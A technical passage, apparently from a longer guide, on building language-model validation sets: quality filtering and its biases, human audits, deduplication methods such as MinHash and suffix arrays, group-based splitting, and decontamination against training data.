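Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. That is worthwhile for training data, because the web has plenty of text to replace any good documents lost. In a validation set, the same rules could remove whole kinds of writing. A poem with short, unpunctuated lines breaks two of them, and a song with a refrain may break the third. FineWeb also drops any document with a curly bracket, a rule taken from C4. This removed only 2.8% of web tokens, but it would remove most C or Java programs.

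Some pipelines delete bad lines instead of whole documents. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) cuts boilerplate lines and rejects a document if the cuts exceed 5% of its tokens. It kept 16% more text than a version that relied on rejecting documents. For validation text, cutting a menu from the top of a page does no harm, but cutting a line from the middle can join two sentences that the author never put together, and the model then has to predict the second from the first. Developers should cut only material around the main text and drop documents that need cuts inside it.

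Text extracted from scans needs further checks. Reflection used a model to read PDF pages for Beam's training data and found that it sometimes repeated a phrase many times or generated text for an empty page. Because invented text can look clean, Reflection identified blank pages from the page image, using contrast and shapes that resemble printed characters. This caught 96.5% of blank pages and wrongly removed 0.06% of clean ones. A separate repetition detector caught 92% of the faulty pages.

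### Classifiers and ratings by a language model

Counting rules miss fluent spam and other text that is well formed but useless, so developers of training data usually add a classifier. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the one behind DCLM, a widely used training corpus:

1. The developers collected about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text and half were random web pages.
2. They trained fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and short word sequences, to tell the two halves apart.
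3. They scored every page in the pool and kept the top 10%.

The choice of good examples made a large difference. Training data selected using Wikipedia as the example of good text gave a main benchmark score of 35.7, compared with 41.0 when the examples were popular explanations from a Reddit forum and a collection of instructions and answers called OpenHermes 2.5. But OpenHermes is synthetic, so the classifier's scores partly reflect resemblance to a chatbot's answers. *MiniCPM4* (2025) also trained its classifier on textbook-style material written by a language model. Gowtham and colleagues kept DCLM's classifier and added another, trained to recognise pages similar to the practice examples of nine question benchmarks, and they accept a page if either classifier scores it highly enough. These choices may suit training data, but they would fill a validation set with text that resembles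 model output or exam questions.

FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, uses ratings instead of reference texts. Its developers had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion the page met. The instructions focused on school-level knowledge so that highly technical pages would not dominate. The developers then trained a smaller model to reproduce the ratings, using 410,000 of these pages for training and the other 50,000 to check it. The final corpus contains the pages that scored at least 3, which make up 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

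Such a score can change without any change in the information on the page. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their content. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across this classifier and two similar ones, 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Three people also rated 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

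A high score does not show that a person wrote the text. In *It's All Training* (2026), which sampled 100 documents from each of six English corpora, a fully synthetic corpus scored highest on FineWeb-Edu's classifier, at 2.23. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring pages from a mixed pool may therefore increase the share of machine-written text that the earlier screening had reduced.

Reflection compared two of these classifiers with its own labels on a small set of web pages chosen to be difficult. It measured how often each classifier scored a random good page above a random bad one. DCLM's classifier did so 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The pages included well-written text on taboo subjects, so the results don't represent ordinary web pages. But they show that a classifier can produce useful training data even when its scores match readers'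 judgments poorly.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter keeps text that a chosen model, often a small one trained on Wikipedia, predicts well. In *DataComp-LM*'s comparison, training on data filtered this way gave a benchmark score of 29.0, compared with 30.2 for a fastText classifier and 27.5 without either filter.

For a validation set, the method has a serious flaw: it favours models that resemble the filtering model. Suppose a model's loss on a document is the document's general difficulty plus a deviation specific to that model. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of difficulty across documents and $\sigma_u$ that of model A's own deviations. If these are independent and normally distributed, keeping the half of the documents with the lowest loss under A changes A's average deviation from zero to

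$$-\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_u^2}}.$$

With $\sigma_t = 0.20$ and $\sigma_u = 0.05$ bits per byte, the change is −0.010. Model B is equally good, but its deviations are unrelated to A's, so it gets no such advantage and A appears to lead by 0.010 bits per byte. A related model whose deviations have the same spread as A's and a correlation of 0.5 with them would gain half as much. Likelihood-based detectors of machine writing cause the opposite bias, because they discard the text that the scoring model predicts best.

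### When the same filter chooses training and validation text

A classifier can create a similar bias through the training data. If developers use it to pick both the training and validation text, models trained on the kind of text it selects get better validation scores.

Nait Saada and colleagues measured this effect, although they were studying training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish a high-quality reference set from web pages, filtered the web pages with it at increasing levels of strictness, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the pages that remained. They also divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filtering became stricter, the models' loss kept falling on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The average loss over the whole reference set fell and then rose. A developer who validated only on the top tenth would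 conclude that stricter filtering always helps, and would miss the point at which it starts to harm prediction of the rest.

The classifier produces this result because it ranks a document $x$ by how much more common such text is in the reference set than in the web pool. An ideal classifier gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of the document in the two collections. A page that would fit well in the reference set still gets a low score if pages like it are also common on the web. The filter therefore favours the part of the reference set that is least like ordinary web text.

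The validation set is more useful unfiltered, because it can then measure how much the filter worsens a model's performance on the kinds of text it removes. A filtered set might predict benchmark results better. In the same experiments, stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the top tenth of the reference set was also the part most similar to those questions. But developers can get benchmark results by running the benchmark, so they don't need the validation set to predict them.

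The problem also affects comparisons between classifiers. Reflection's finding that its own classifier picked better training data than DCLM's is convincing only if neither classifier chose the validation text. Developers should choose validation documents without using any of the filters they are comparing. If they need a model to find damaged documents, it should be unrelated to the models they will score and should only flag documents for a person to check.

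### Text that a model selected or altered

A model that selects documents doesn't change their wording, so the bias it introduces comes from which documents it keeps. A developer can measure this bias by saving the rejected documents and scoring a random sample of them. If model A scores better on the accepted documents and model B scores better on the intact rejected ones, the filter is affecting the ranking. Adding the wrongly rejected documents back in the right proportion corrects this.

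A model that alters documents changes the tokens that other models must predict. Keeping the rejected documents doesn't help, because the accepted ones no longer contain the author's words, so the developer needs the originals. The experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz shows why the order of the steps matters. If a model tidies pages before a classifier scores them, the tidied versions will pass more often and the set will fill with machine-processed text.

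Li and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to select documents, so their set may favour the kinds of writing that GPT-4o rates highly, but the ratings did not add GPT-4o's phrasing to the text. Scanned books are more likely to contain altered text. Cargnelutti and colleagues released the original scanned text of each volume and, where suitable, a processed version, so developers can compare the two to see what the processing changed.

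### Whose writing the filters favour

Filters trained on reference text also favour some writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which separates random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.

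Each school or neighbourhood factor had a small effect. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score, as was a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about presidential politics scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than pieces about food.

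The scores were also only weakly related to other measures of good writing. Reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores. Among 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

Two years later, in *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. They confirmed that quality classifiers act largely as topic filters. When set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, their version of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher, but the scores of pages from a country had no significant relationship with its economic output. Contrary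 to the researchers' expectations, the filters also kept individuals' pages more often than organisations'. The filters' selections are thus more closely related to subject and style than to social status, though these overlap.

Quality rankings depend on the scoring method as well as the reference text. Lucy and colleagues trained both a classifier and a perplexity filter on Wikipedia, and the two ranked 50 topics quite differently (correlation 0.38). The perplexity filter's ranking was much closer to an English-identification program's (0.86) than to the classifier's.

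*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so formal reference text doesn't always produce this bias. One weakness of the study is that an automatic classifier chose the pages. Annotators read C4 pages that the classifier had given a probability above 0.8 of being in African American Language, and found features of the dialect in only 23% to 31% of them. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter should perhaps remove. The study shows a risk for dialect text but doesn't reliably estimate its size.

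### Setting thresholds within each domain

A threshold that works for news articles may remove most of the text in another domain. Reflection applied the usual web rules to the mathematics, science and code pages it had chosen for Beam, and found that the rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each domain. It therefore developed separate rules for each domain, which removed 68% of general English web text, 45% of mathematics, 18% of code and 15% of other science and technology. For program files, it set separate limits on file size and line length for each programming language.

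Quality scores also favour some kinds of text over others. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 domains and found that a single FineWeb-Edu threshold would strongly over-represent some domains, with science among the highest-scoring. Even if the developer fixes each domain's share of the validation set, too strict a threshold can leave a domain with only its most formal or educational documents.

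To choose rules for a domain, Reflection scored a random sample of documents and calculated the efficiency of each possible rule $F$:

$$e(F) = \frac{\bar q_{\text{keep}} - \bar q}{r},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average score before filtering, $\bar q_{\text{keep}}$ the average afterwards, and $r$ the share of tokens removed. Staff read examples of what each leading rule would remove and keep before choosing one, and repeated the process until further rules gained too little. Reflection's scores came from a language model. For a validation set, human labels are safer, with 1 for an intact document and 0 for a damaged one.

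Suppose 90% of the text in a forum domain is intact. One rule removes 8% of the text, and 97% of the rest is intact, for an efficiency of 0.88. A stricter rule removes 30%, and 98% of the rest is intact, for an efficiency of 0.27. The first rule discards intact text amounting to less than 1% of the domain, while the stricter rule discards 21% and raises the intact share by only one more percentage point. The first rule is better, and readers can look for the damaged documents that remain.

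### Human audit

After filtering, people should read a random sample of the set using written criteria. Factual questions work better than general impressions. In *Data Caricatures*, annotators agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had probably written a text (a kappa of 0.62, where chance gives 0). They agreed much less on whether it was appropriate for a language model to generate (0.19), and no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes. An audit could use criteria like these:

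| Reason for rejection | What the reader looks for |
|---|---|
| Truncation | The text starts or stops mid-sentence, or a section is missing |
| Leftover material | Menus, cookie notices, markup or page headers interrupt the text |
| Scanning errors | Wrong characters make words unreadable, or columns run together |
| Spam | The page consists of keywords, or exists only to attract clicks |
| Wrong label | The language or domain differs from the one recorded |

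Two readers should judge each document independently, without knowing its quality score, and record a reason for every rejection. Simple agreement is misleading when bad documents are rare, so the developer should calculate kappa from the observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If each reader rejects 5% of the documents and they agree on 97%, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is 0.68. The readers should discuss their disagreements, clarify the criteria that caused them, and judge a new batch if kappa is low.

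The reasons for rejection show what to fix. If most rejected documents stop at the same length, the extraction program is probably cutting them off, and extracting them again is better than deleting them. The readers should also check a sample of what the filters removed. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered topics, they found lists of product names and specifications, which helped explain the filters' behaviour.

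Sometimes the sample contains no bad documents. If a share $p$ of the set is bad, the chance that $n$ random documents are all good is $(1-p)^n$. The highest share still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a random sample of 300 documents contains no bad ones, the rule of three puts the true share of bad documents in the set below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One bad document in the sample raises that limit to about 1.6%. Deleting that document barely changes the share in the rest of the set, so the developer should find the cause, correct it throughout the set and draw a new sample.

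The limit covers only damage that the readers can recognise. If they catch 80% of bad documents, a sample of 300 in which they find none puts the true share of bad documents below about 1.25%. The limit also applies to the whole set, not to each domain. A domain that supplies 5% of the documents would have about 15 in the sample, and finding no bad documents among 15 is compatible with a bad share of up to 18%. Each domain that gets its own score therefore needs its own audit.

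When document lengths vary widely, the share of bad documents in a random sample is a poor estimate of the share of bad text, since one damaged book may contain more text than hundreds of forum posts. To estimate the share of bytes in bad text, the developer can pick random byte positions in the set and have readers judge the passage around each one.

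## Removing duplicates and splitting the corpus

A text can pass every origin and quality check and still occur many times in the corpus. Copies within the validation set distort the average score, and copies in the training data expose the model to text it is supposed to be tested on. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found both problems in C4. One 61-word passage of promotional text occurred 61 times in the validation set and 61,036 times in the training data.

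A random split makes the second problem almost certain. Suppose a corpus contains $k$ copies of a document, and each copy independently has a probability $f$ of going into the validation set. If one copy lands there, the chance that all the others do too is $f^{k-1}$, so the chance that at least one is in the training data is

$$P = 1 - f^{\,k-1}.$$

If a document appears twice in a corpus and a random 1% of documents is held out for validation, a copy in the validation set has a 99% chance of having its twin in the training set. With three copies, the chance of at least one twin in training is 99.99%. Even with 10% held out, the chance is 90% for two copies. Developers therefore have to find the copies before they split the corpus, then either keep only one or put all of them on the same side of the split. They also have to split before deliberately repeating any source. Gao and colleagues,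 for example, gave Wikipedia extra weight by including it three times in each full pass over the Pile.

### Copies of whole documents

Exact duplicates take the least computation to find. In one pass through the corpus, a program removes trivial differences, such as extra spaces, and computes a hash of each document, a short number that is always the same for the same text. Documents with equal hashes are almost certainly copies. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, reports saving memory with a Bloom filter, a fixed-size table that records which hashes have already occurred. The filter sometimes flags a new text as a repeat but never misses a real one.

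Exact hashing misses any copy with a single changed character. Lee and colleagues found two versions of a news report that were identical except that one began with a place name and the other with the agency's initials. Comparing every pair of documents would find such cases, but C4 has 360 million documents, which make about 65 quadrillion pairs. MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons:

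1. The program breaks each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. This is the Jaccard index.
2. It applies a hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps the smallest result. Two documents get the same smallest result with probability $s$, because every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to produce it, and the results agree only if both documents contain that shingle. Repeating this with other hash functions gives each document a signature of perhaps a hundred numbers.
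3. It divides the signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers each. Two documents become a candidate pair if all the numbers agree in at least one band.
4. It compares the candidates more closely and joins matching pairs into clusters.

All $r$ numbers in a band agree with probability $s^r$, so the chance that two documents become candidates is

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

With 20 bands of five numbers, the chance is 99.96% at a similarity of 0.8 and 47% at 0.5. Published settings vary widely. The table compares this example with the settings used by Lee and colleagues, by Kocur for old Polish print, by *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) for a multilingual training corpus, and by *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) for a mathematical one.

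| Settings | Numbers per document | Found at 0.5 | Found at 0.8 | Found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 20 bands of 5 | 100 | 47% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| Kocur: 8 bands of 8 | 64 | 3% | 77% | 99% |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match*: 14 bands of 8 | 112 | 5% | 92% | 99.96% |
| *Nemotron-CC-Math*: 20 bands of 13 | 260 | 0.2% | 68% | 99.7% |
| Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 | 9,000 | 0.04% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

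Deduplication with a stated threshold of 0.8 can therefore miss many pairs at that similarity. The *Nemotron-CC-Math* settings target 0.8 but miss about a third of the pairs with exactly that similarity. Similarity values also aren't fully comparable across these projects, because some built shingles from words and others from characters.

The Jaccard index also falls quickly when small changes are scattered through a text. If one word in twenty differs at random, only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of five-word shingles survive, and the similarity is 0.63. With a threshold of 0.8, such a copy would count as a different document. The two texts would be 95% alike by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Reflection applies exact hashing to its training data, then MinHash to find candidates, then a form of edit distance to check them.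 For a validation set, it makes sense to set MinHash to return more candidates and use edit distance to reject the false matches, because missing a match can leak a whole text, which is worse than losing one usable document.

MinHash also misses a short document inside a long one. If a page of 200 shingles appears in full within a page of 2,000, the similarity is only 0.1, even though the training data contains the whole shorter page. Kocur therefore measured containment, the share of a held-out document's five-word shingles that occur anywhere in the training data. After MinHash had removed 418 of about 298,000 documents, 51 of the 2,944 documents drawn for validation were still at least 90% contained in the training data. They included newspaper issues catalogued under two identifiers, with a similarity of about 0.75, and books scanned by two libraries.

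Kocur moved each held-out document back to the training set if at least half of it was contained there, then measured again because a returned document can overlap with one that is still held out. After three rounds, 180 documents, about 6% of the sample, had been returned, and none of the remaining held-out documents reached 50%.

Clustering can group dissimilar documents through chaining. If document A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. Most clusters that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. Chaining is a reason for caution when deleting documents, but it does little harm when clusters only determine which side of the split documents go to.

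Finding near-duplicates in C4 took about 41.5 kWh, less than 1% of the energy Lee and colleagues estimated for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the corpus. Finding them is harder when a corpus keeps growing, because each new batch needs comparing with everything collected earlier. *FOLD* (2026) addresses this by linking similar documents in a graph, so that a search can quickly find the closest matches.

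### Repeated passages and similar meanings

Two otherwise different documents can share a long passage. To find these passages, Lee and colleagues joined the whole corpus into one sequence and built a suffix array, a list of every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Repeated passages are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them all by comparing neighbours.

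The researchers found no false matches when they inspected repeats of 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to set a safe minimum of 50. Building the array for C4 took under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 768 GB of memory, and the array filled 1.5 TB. Repeated passages contained 7.18% of the tokens in C4's training data.

This method misses passages that differ every few words, such as flight adverts in which only the cities and dates change. It also can't find repeats in documents shorter than the minimum length, which excluded 90% of LM1B, a collection of single sentences from the news. Lee and colleagues cut repeated passages out of training documents, but developers should avoid doing this to validation documents and instead review or reject any document that contains a repeated passage.

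Comparing embeddings can identify documents that are similar in meaning or built from one template. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) applied an existing method, SemDeDup, to web pages already deduplicated with MinHash. They embedded each page using a 125-million-parameter model's internal representation of the page's last token, then clustered the embeddings. Within each cluster, SemDeDup removes pages whose embeddings are very close to another page's. The researchers had noticed dense clusters of pages that MinHash had missed, including shoe adverts generated from one template.

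Embedding 400 billion tokens took about 888 GPU hours, and clustering took another day on an ordinary 96-core machine. The method can miss duplicates that fall into different clusters, and it can match two independent reports of the same football game. Its results also depend on the embedding model. For a validation set, it is therefore better for suggesting groups for a person to inspect than for deleting documents automatically.

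### Overlap in standard datasets

Lee and colleagues used MinHash followed by edit distance to search for near-duplicates across the official splits of four datasets. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 14.35% of validation examples had a near-duplicate in the training data. The figure was 4.92% for LM1B, 4.60% for C4 and 0.72% for Wiki-40B, a cleaned version of Wikipedia. RealNews and C4 had already been filtered for duplicates. The RealNews filter compared only web addresses and the first 100 characters of each article, so it could miss a reprint with a different opening line.

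The researchers then scored existing models separately on the validation examples with and without near-duplicates in training. The table gives the perplexities.

| Model | Dataset | All examples | With near-duplicate | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

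The duplicates made Transformer-XL's loss per token look 2.5% better than it was on unique text. They improved GROVER-XL's loss by 1.4% and the smaller GROVER-Base's by 0.7%, so overlap can also exaggerate the benefit of a larger model. But these figures don't isolate the effect of leakage, because text that occurs many times is often formulaic and easy to predict anyway.

Lee and colleagues got better evidence by training models with the same design on the original C4 and on two versions without duplicates, one cleaned with MinHash and the other with the suffix array. When a text had copies in both splits, they kept the validation copy and removed the training copies. The 110-million-parameter models had similar perplexities on unique validation text, whichever version they had trained on. On validation text with duplicates in the original training data, the models trained on the cleaned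 versions had significantly higher perplexity than those trained on the original. The 1.5-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Every model was tested on the same validation text, so the text's difficulty can't explain the gap. A developer using C4's full validation set to decide whether to deduplicate would overrate the original corpus, because its training split contains copies of some validation text.

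*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) later tested the same models and confirmed that deduplication reduced memorisation of text that occurred up to about 100 times in the original corpus. Deduplication did not help with text that occurred more often, perhaps because some near-copies had survived.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the effect of such near-copies. They added 100-token passages and altered copies to the training data of four small models, then tested how easily they could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on a passage. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy. In one model, inserting a random token after every 20 tokens left 83% of the effect, although no 50-token match remained.

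Such near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a corpus from which document-level deduplication had removed almost half the bytes. They picked 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times. After scanning 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each passage had about 4,000 further near-copies with at most 14 edits. Some of the passages came from Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow one template. The passages were far more repetitive than typical text, so these figures don't measure how much deduplication usually misses.

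It is less clear whether a translation or paraphrase in the training data also counts as a leak. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, paraphrases had only 13% to 34% of the effect of an exact copy, and those that shared more words with the original had a larger effect. But Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that meaning matters more as models become more capable. They measured the direction in which training on a document would move a model's parameters. In weak models, the directions for a document and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, they were consistently more similar.

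The two results are compatible because Shilov and colleagues used small models and measured memorisation of exact wording. Neither team measured how much having a translation in the training set lowers validation loss on the original. Until someone does, it is safer to keep known translations on the same side of the split.

### Web text close to the training data

Web validation text can be very similar to training text even after deduplication. Tirumala and colleagues measured the distance in embedding space from each validation document to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Documents from three web collections, including C4, were closer to the training data than those from other validation sets. In C4, the closest documents had the lowest perplexity.

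The researchers then trained models on data from which they had removed pages in crowded regions of the embedding space. On average, these models did better on the non-web validation sets and on 16 benchmark tasks, but worse on the web validation sets. Performance fell most on the documents that had been easiest, which were those with close neighbours in the training data. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, those with better web perplexity tended to have slightly worse benchmark accuracy. A developer who validated only on web pages would have rejected a method that improved almost all the other results.

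This doesn't prove that the web scores were wrong. The method is designed to remove common kinds of web page, so a model trained on the remaining pages may really be worse at predicting them. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the loss of near-copies. Worse predictions hardly matter if the validation pages are mostly adverts made from a template, but they do matter if the pages are ordinary news reports. Reading a sample of the closest pairs would help show which kind they are.

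The problem probably grows with the training corpus. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and measured how close each was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, the neighbours were much closer than the trend in smaller samples predicted. A validation page with no close neighbour in the training data of a small experiment may therefore have one in the full training corpus.

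### Splitting by group

Metadata can reveal some related documents that duplicate searches miss. If related documents are likely to share text, the developer should keep them on the same side of the split.

| Group | What its documents may share | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Signatures, stock phrases, reused paragraphs | Account or author name |
| Site | Menus, disclaimers, page templates | Web domain |
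| Thread | Quoted messages, replies to the same question | Thread number |
| Code repository | Licence headers, copied functions, shared variable names | Repository name, with all its forks |
| Book | Most of the text, perhaps in different spelling | Author and title in a library catalogue |

Metadata is necessary because, for example, neither MinHash nor the containment test can match editions of a book that differ in spelling, such as those in Kocur's corpus. Catalogue entries can match them if the titles agree.

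The choice of group changes what the score measures. If a developer splits a forum's posts by thread, the model may have trained on other posts by the same people, and the score measures how well it predicts new discussions among familiar writers. Splitting by author tests the model on new writers, who are usually harder to predict. Keeping every thread and every author within a single group can join nearly the whole forum into one group, because shared authors link the threads. A developer can instead choose the validation authors first and discard every thread that mixes them with training authors.

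Hashing each group's name is a convenient way to assign groups. A group goes into the validation set if the last two digits of its hash are 00, which selects about 1% of groups. Documents added later automatically go to the same side of the split as the rest of their group. The developer should also cap the amount of text from each group, since one large site could fill a whole domain. Texts from one group tend to be alike, so a hundred pages from one site give less information about a model than a hundred pages from different sites.

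When domains overlap, splitting each one separately can put the same page in one domain's validation set and another's training set. Reid and colleagues built separate training, validation and test sets for each domain in *M2D2*, but allowed a page into a validation or test set only if it belonged to no other domain at the same level of the hierarchy. This prevents such leaks but also removes interdisciplinary pages from the evaluation. Assigning each page to training, validation or test before copying it into its domains would prevent the leaks and keep those pages.

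The order of the files can also bias a split. Kocur's training program, like much similar code, sorts the files by name and by default holds out the last 1% of the text. In his corpus, each file name began with a code for its source, so this default would have held out all 2,714 documents from the library of transcribed literature. These would have made up 73.8% of the validation text, although that library supplies less than 1% of the corpus. He instead drew 1% of the documents at random from each source and published the list.

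### Repetition as part of the language

One objection to removing duplicates is that people do repeat text. Contracts reuse clauses, programs carry licence notices, and court rulings quote statutes. A model in use will process such text, so a validation set without the repetition misrepresents the language. Lee and colleagues acknowledge some of the drawbacks. For example, licences recur for legal reasons, and text that credits a source often recurs across documents, so deleting repeated passages can remove the credit and leave the content.

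The objection is strongest for short repeats. Lee and colleagues found that repeats of fewer than 10 tokens accounted for about 90% of tokens, so removing them would destroy ordinary language. For longer passages, *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes keeping several copies of the shorter ones if they recur a few times, and reducing long or very frequent ones towards a single copy. The number of copies kept of a shorter passage peaks when it occurs about 33 times. This method is for training data, where a few extra copies do little harm, but even one copy of a training passage in a validation set is text the model has already seen.

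For boilerplate that makes up a whole document, the developer can keep one copy, hold the entire group out of training, and record how many copies there were. If document $i$ has $c_i$ copies, a length of $B_i$ bytes and a score of $s_i$ bits per byte, the score on text as it originally occurred is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i c_i B_i s_i}{\sum_i c_i B_i}.$$

Setting every $c_i$ to 1 gives the score without repetition. A large difference between the two scores means that much of the result depends on boilerplate.

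Quotations need different treatment, because the text around them is original. If a 2,000-word ruling includes 150 words of a well-known statute, and a model scores 0.10 bits per byte on the statute and 0.641 on the rest, its score on the whole ruling is 0.600, about 6% lower than on the original text alone. Rejecting such rulings would leave mainly those that quote no law, which are unusual. Cutting out the statute would make the judge's next paragraph harder to follow. It is better to leave the quotation in place as context and calculate the score both with and without its tokens. The first score includes the model's familiarity with the law, which is useful to a lawyer, and the second measures only how well the model predicts what the judge wrote.

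## Removing overlap with the training data

Splitting a corpus by group protects the validation set only from copies within that corpus. Developers often add training sources later, and many take their validation text from a different source. In either case, they have to compare the finished validation set with all of the training data and delete each match from one or the other, a step known as decontamination.

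### Which side to delete

Deleting the validation document takes less compute than deleting the matching text from the training data, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. It therefore also works for a model that someone else trained, as long as the training data is public. However, it skews the validation set. Matching documents tend to contain text that people reprint and quote, such as court rulings, speeches and press releases, so the remaining set consists mainly of writing that nobody copied.

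Deleting overlapping documents can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B are equally good. Without leakage, each would score 0.50 bits per byte on the 5% of the set that overlaps with A's training data, and 0.65 on the rest. If the developer deletes the overlap for A but scores B on the full set, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.6425, so B looks 1.2% better. To score every model on the same text, the developer has to delete any document that overlaps with any model's training data, and each additional model can shrink the set further.

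Deleting the overlapping documents from the training data leaves the validation set whole. The developer has to do this before training, repeat it for each new validation set, and apply it to every corpus under comparison. This usually removes little training text. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) searched about 155 million English web documents for matches with question benchmarks and flagged 34,969 documents, or 0.02%. (The paper prints 0.0002%, which is apparently the fraction 0.0002 with a percent sign added.) They trained one 600-million-parameter model with these documents and another without them, and the two had similar benchmark scores throughout training.

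Removing overlapping questions from a benchmark and removing overlapping documents from the training data test slightly different things. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied a filter that selects training documents whose word frequencies resemble those of chosen benchmarks. They checked whether leaked questions explained the filter's advantage over random selection. Dropping the flagged questions changed the advantage by at most 0.05 percentage points. Deleting the flagged documents, selecting again and retraining reduced it from 4.13 to 3.40 points. Dropping a question removes only the benefit of having seen that question, while deleting a document also removes anything it taught the model about other questions. The second result comes from comparing single training runs, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

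*Hubble* (2025), which describes a set of models for research on memorisation, combines both approaches. The developers deleted training documents that matched their longer passages. Short test questions would have matched too many documents, so they dropped those questions. Validation samples of running text are usually long, so a developer who trains all the models under comparison should normally delete the matching training documents. If one validation document matches hundreds of training documents, dropping the validation document is simpler.

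### Matching whole paragraphs

Before training the six models they compared on Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues deleted every training document that shared a paragraph with the benchmark. They used a Bloom filter, the fixed-size table that also helps to find exact duplicates:

1. They split the evaluation text into paragraphs at line breaks and ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, along with those containing only punctuation, spaces or emoji.
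2. Several hash functions turned each remaining paragraph into positions in a table of bits, and the program set those bits to 1.
3. The program hashed every training paragraph in the same way. If any of its bits was still 0, the paragraph was not in the evaluation data. If all were 1, it counted as a match.
4. They deleted the whole training document if any of its paragraphs matched.

The table can be small because it stores only the evaluation text. With $b$ bits per paragraph and the best number of hash functions, the chance of a false match is about

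$$2^{-b \ln 2}.$$

For two million paragraphs at 40 bits each, the table takes 10 MB and gives a false match about once in 200 million lookups. A suffix array needs memory proportional to the size of the training corpus.

| Training corpus | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.753% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 0.733% |
| RedPajama | 0.099% |
| Dolma | 0.062% |
| C4 | 0.010% |
| mC4-en | 0.002% |

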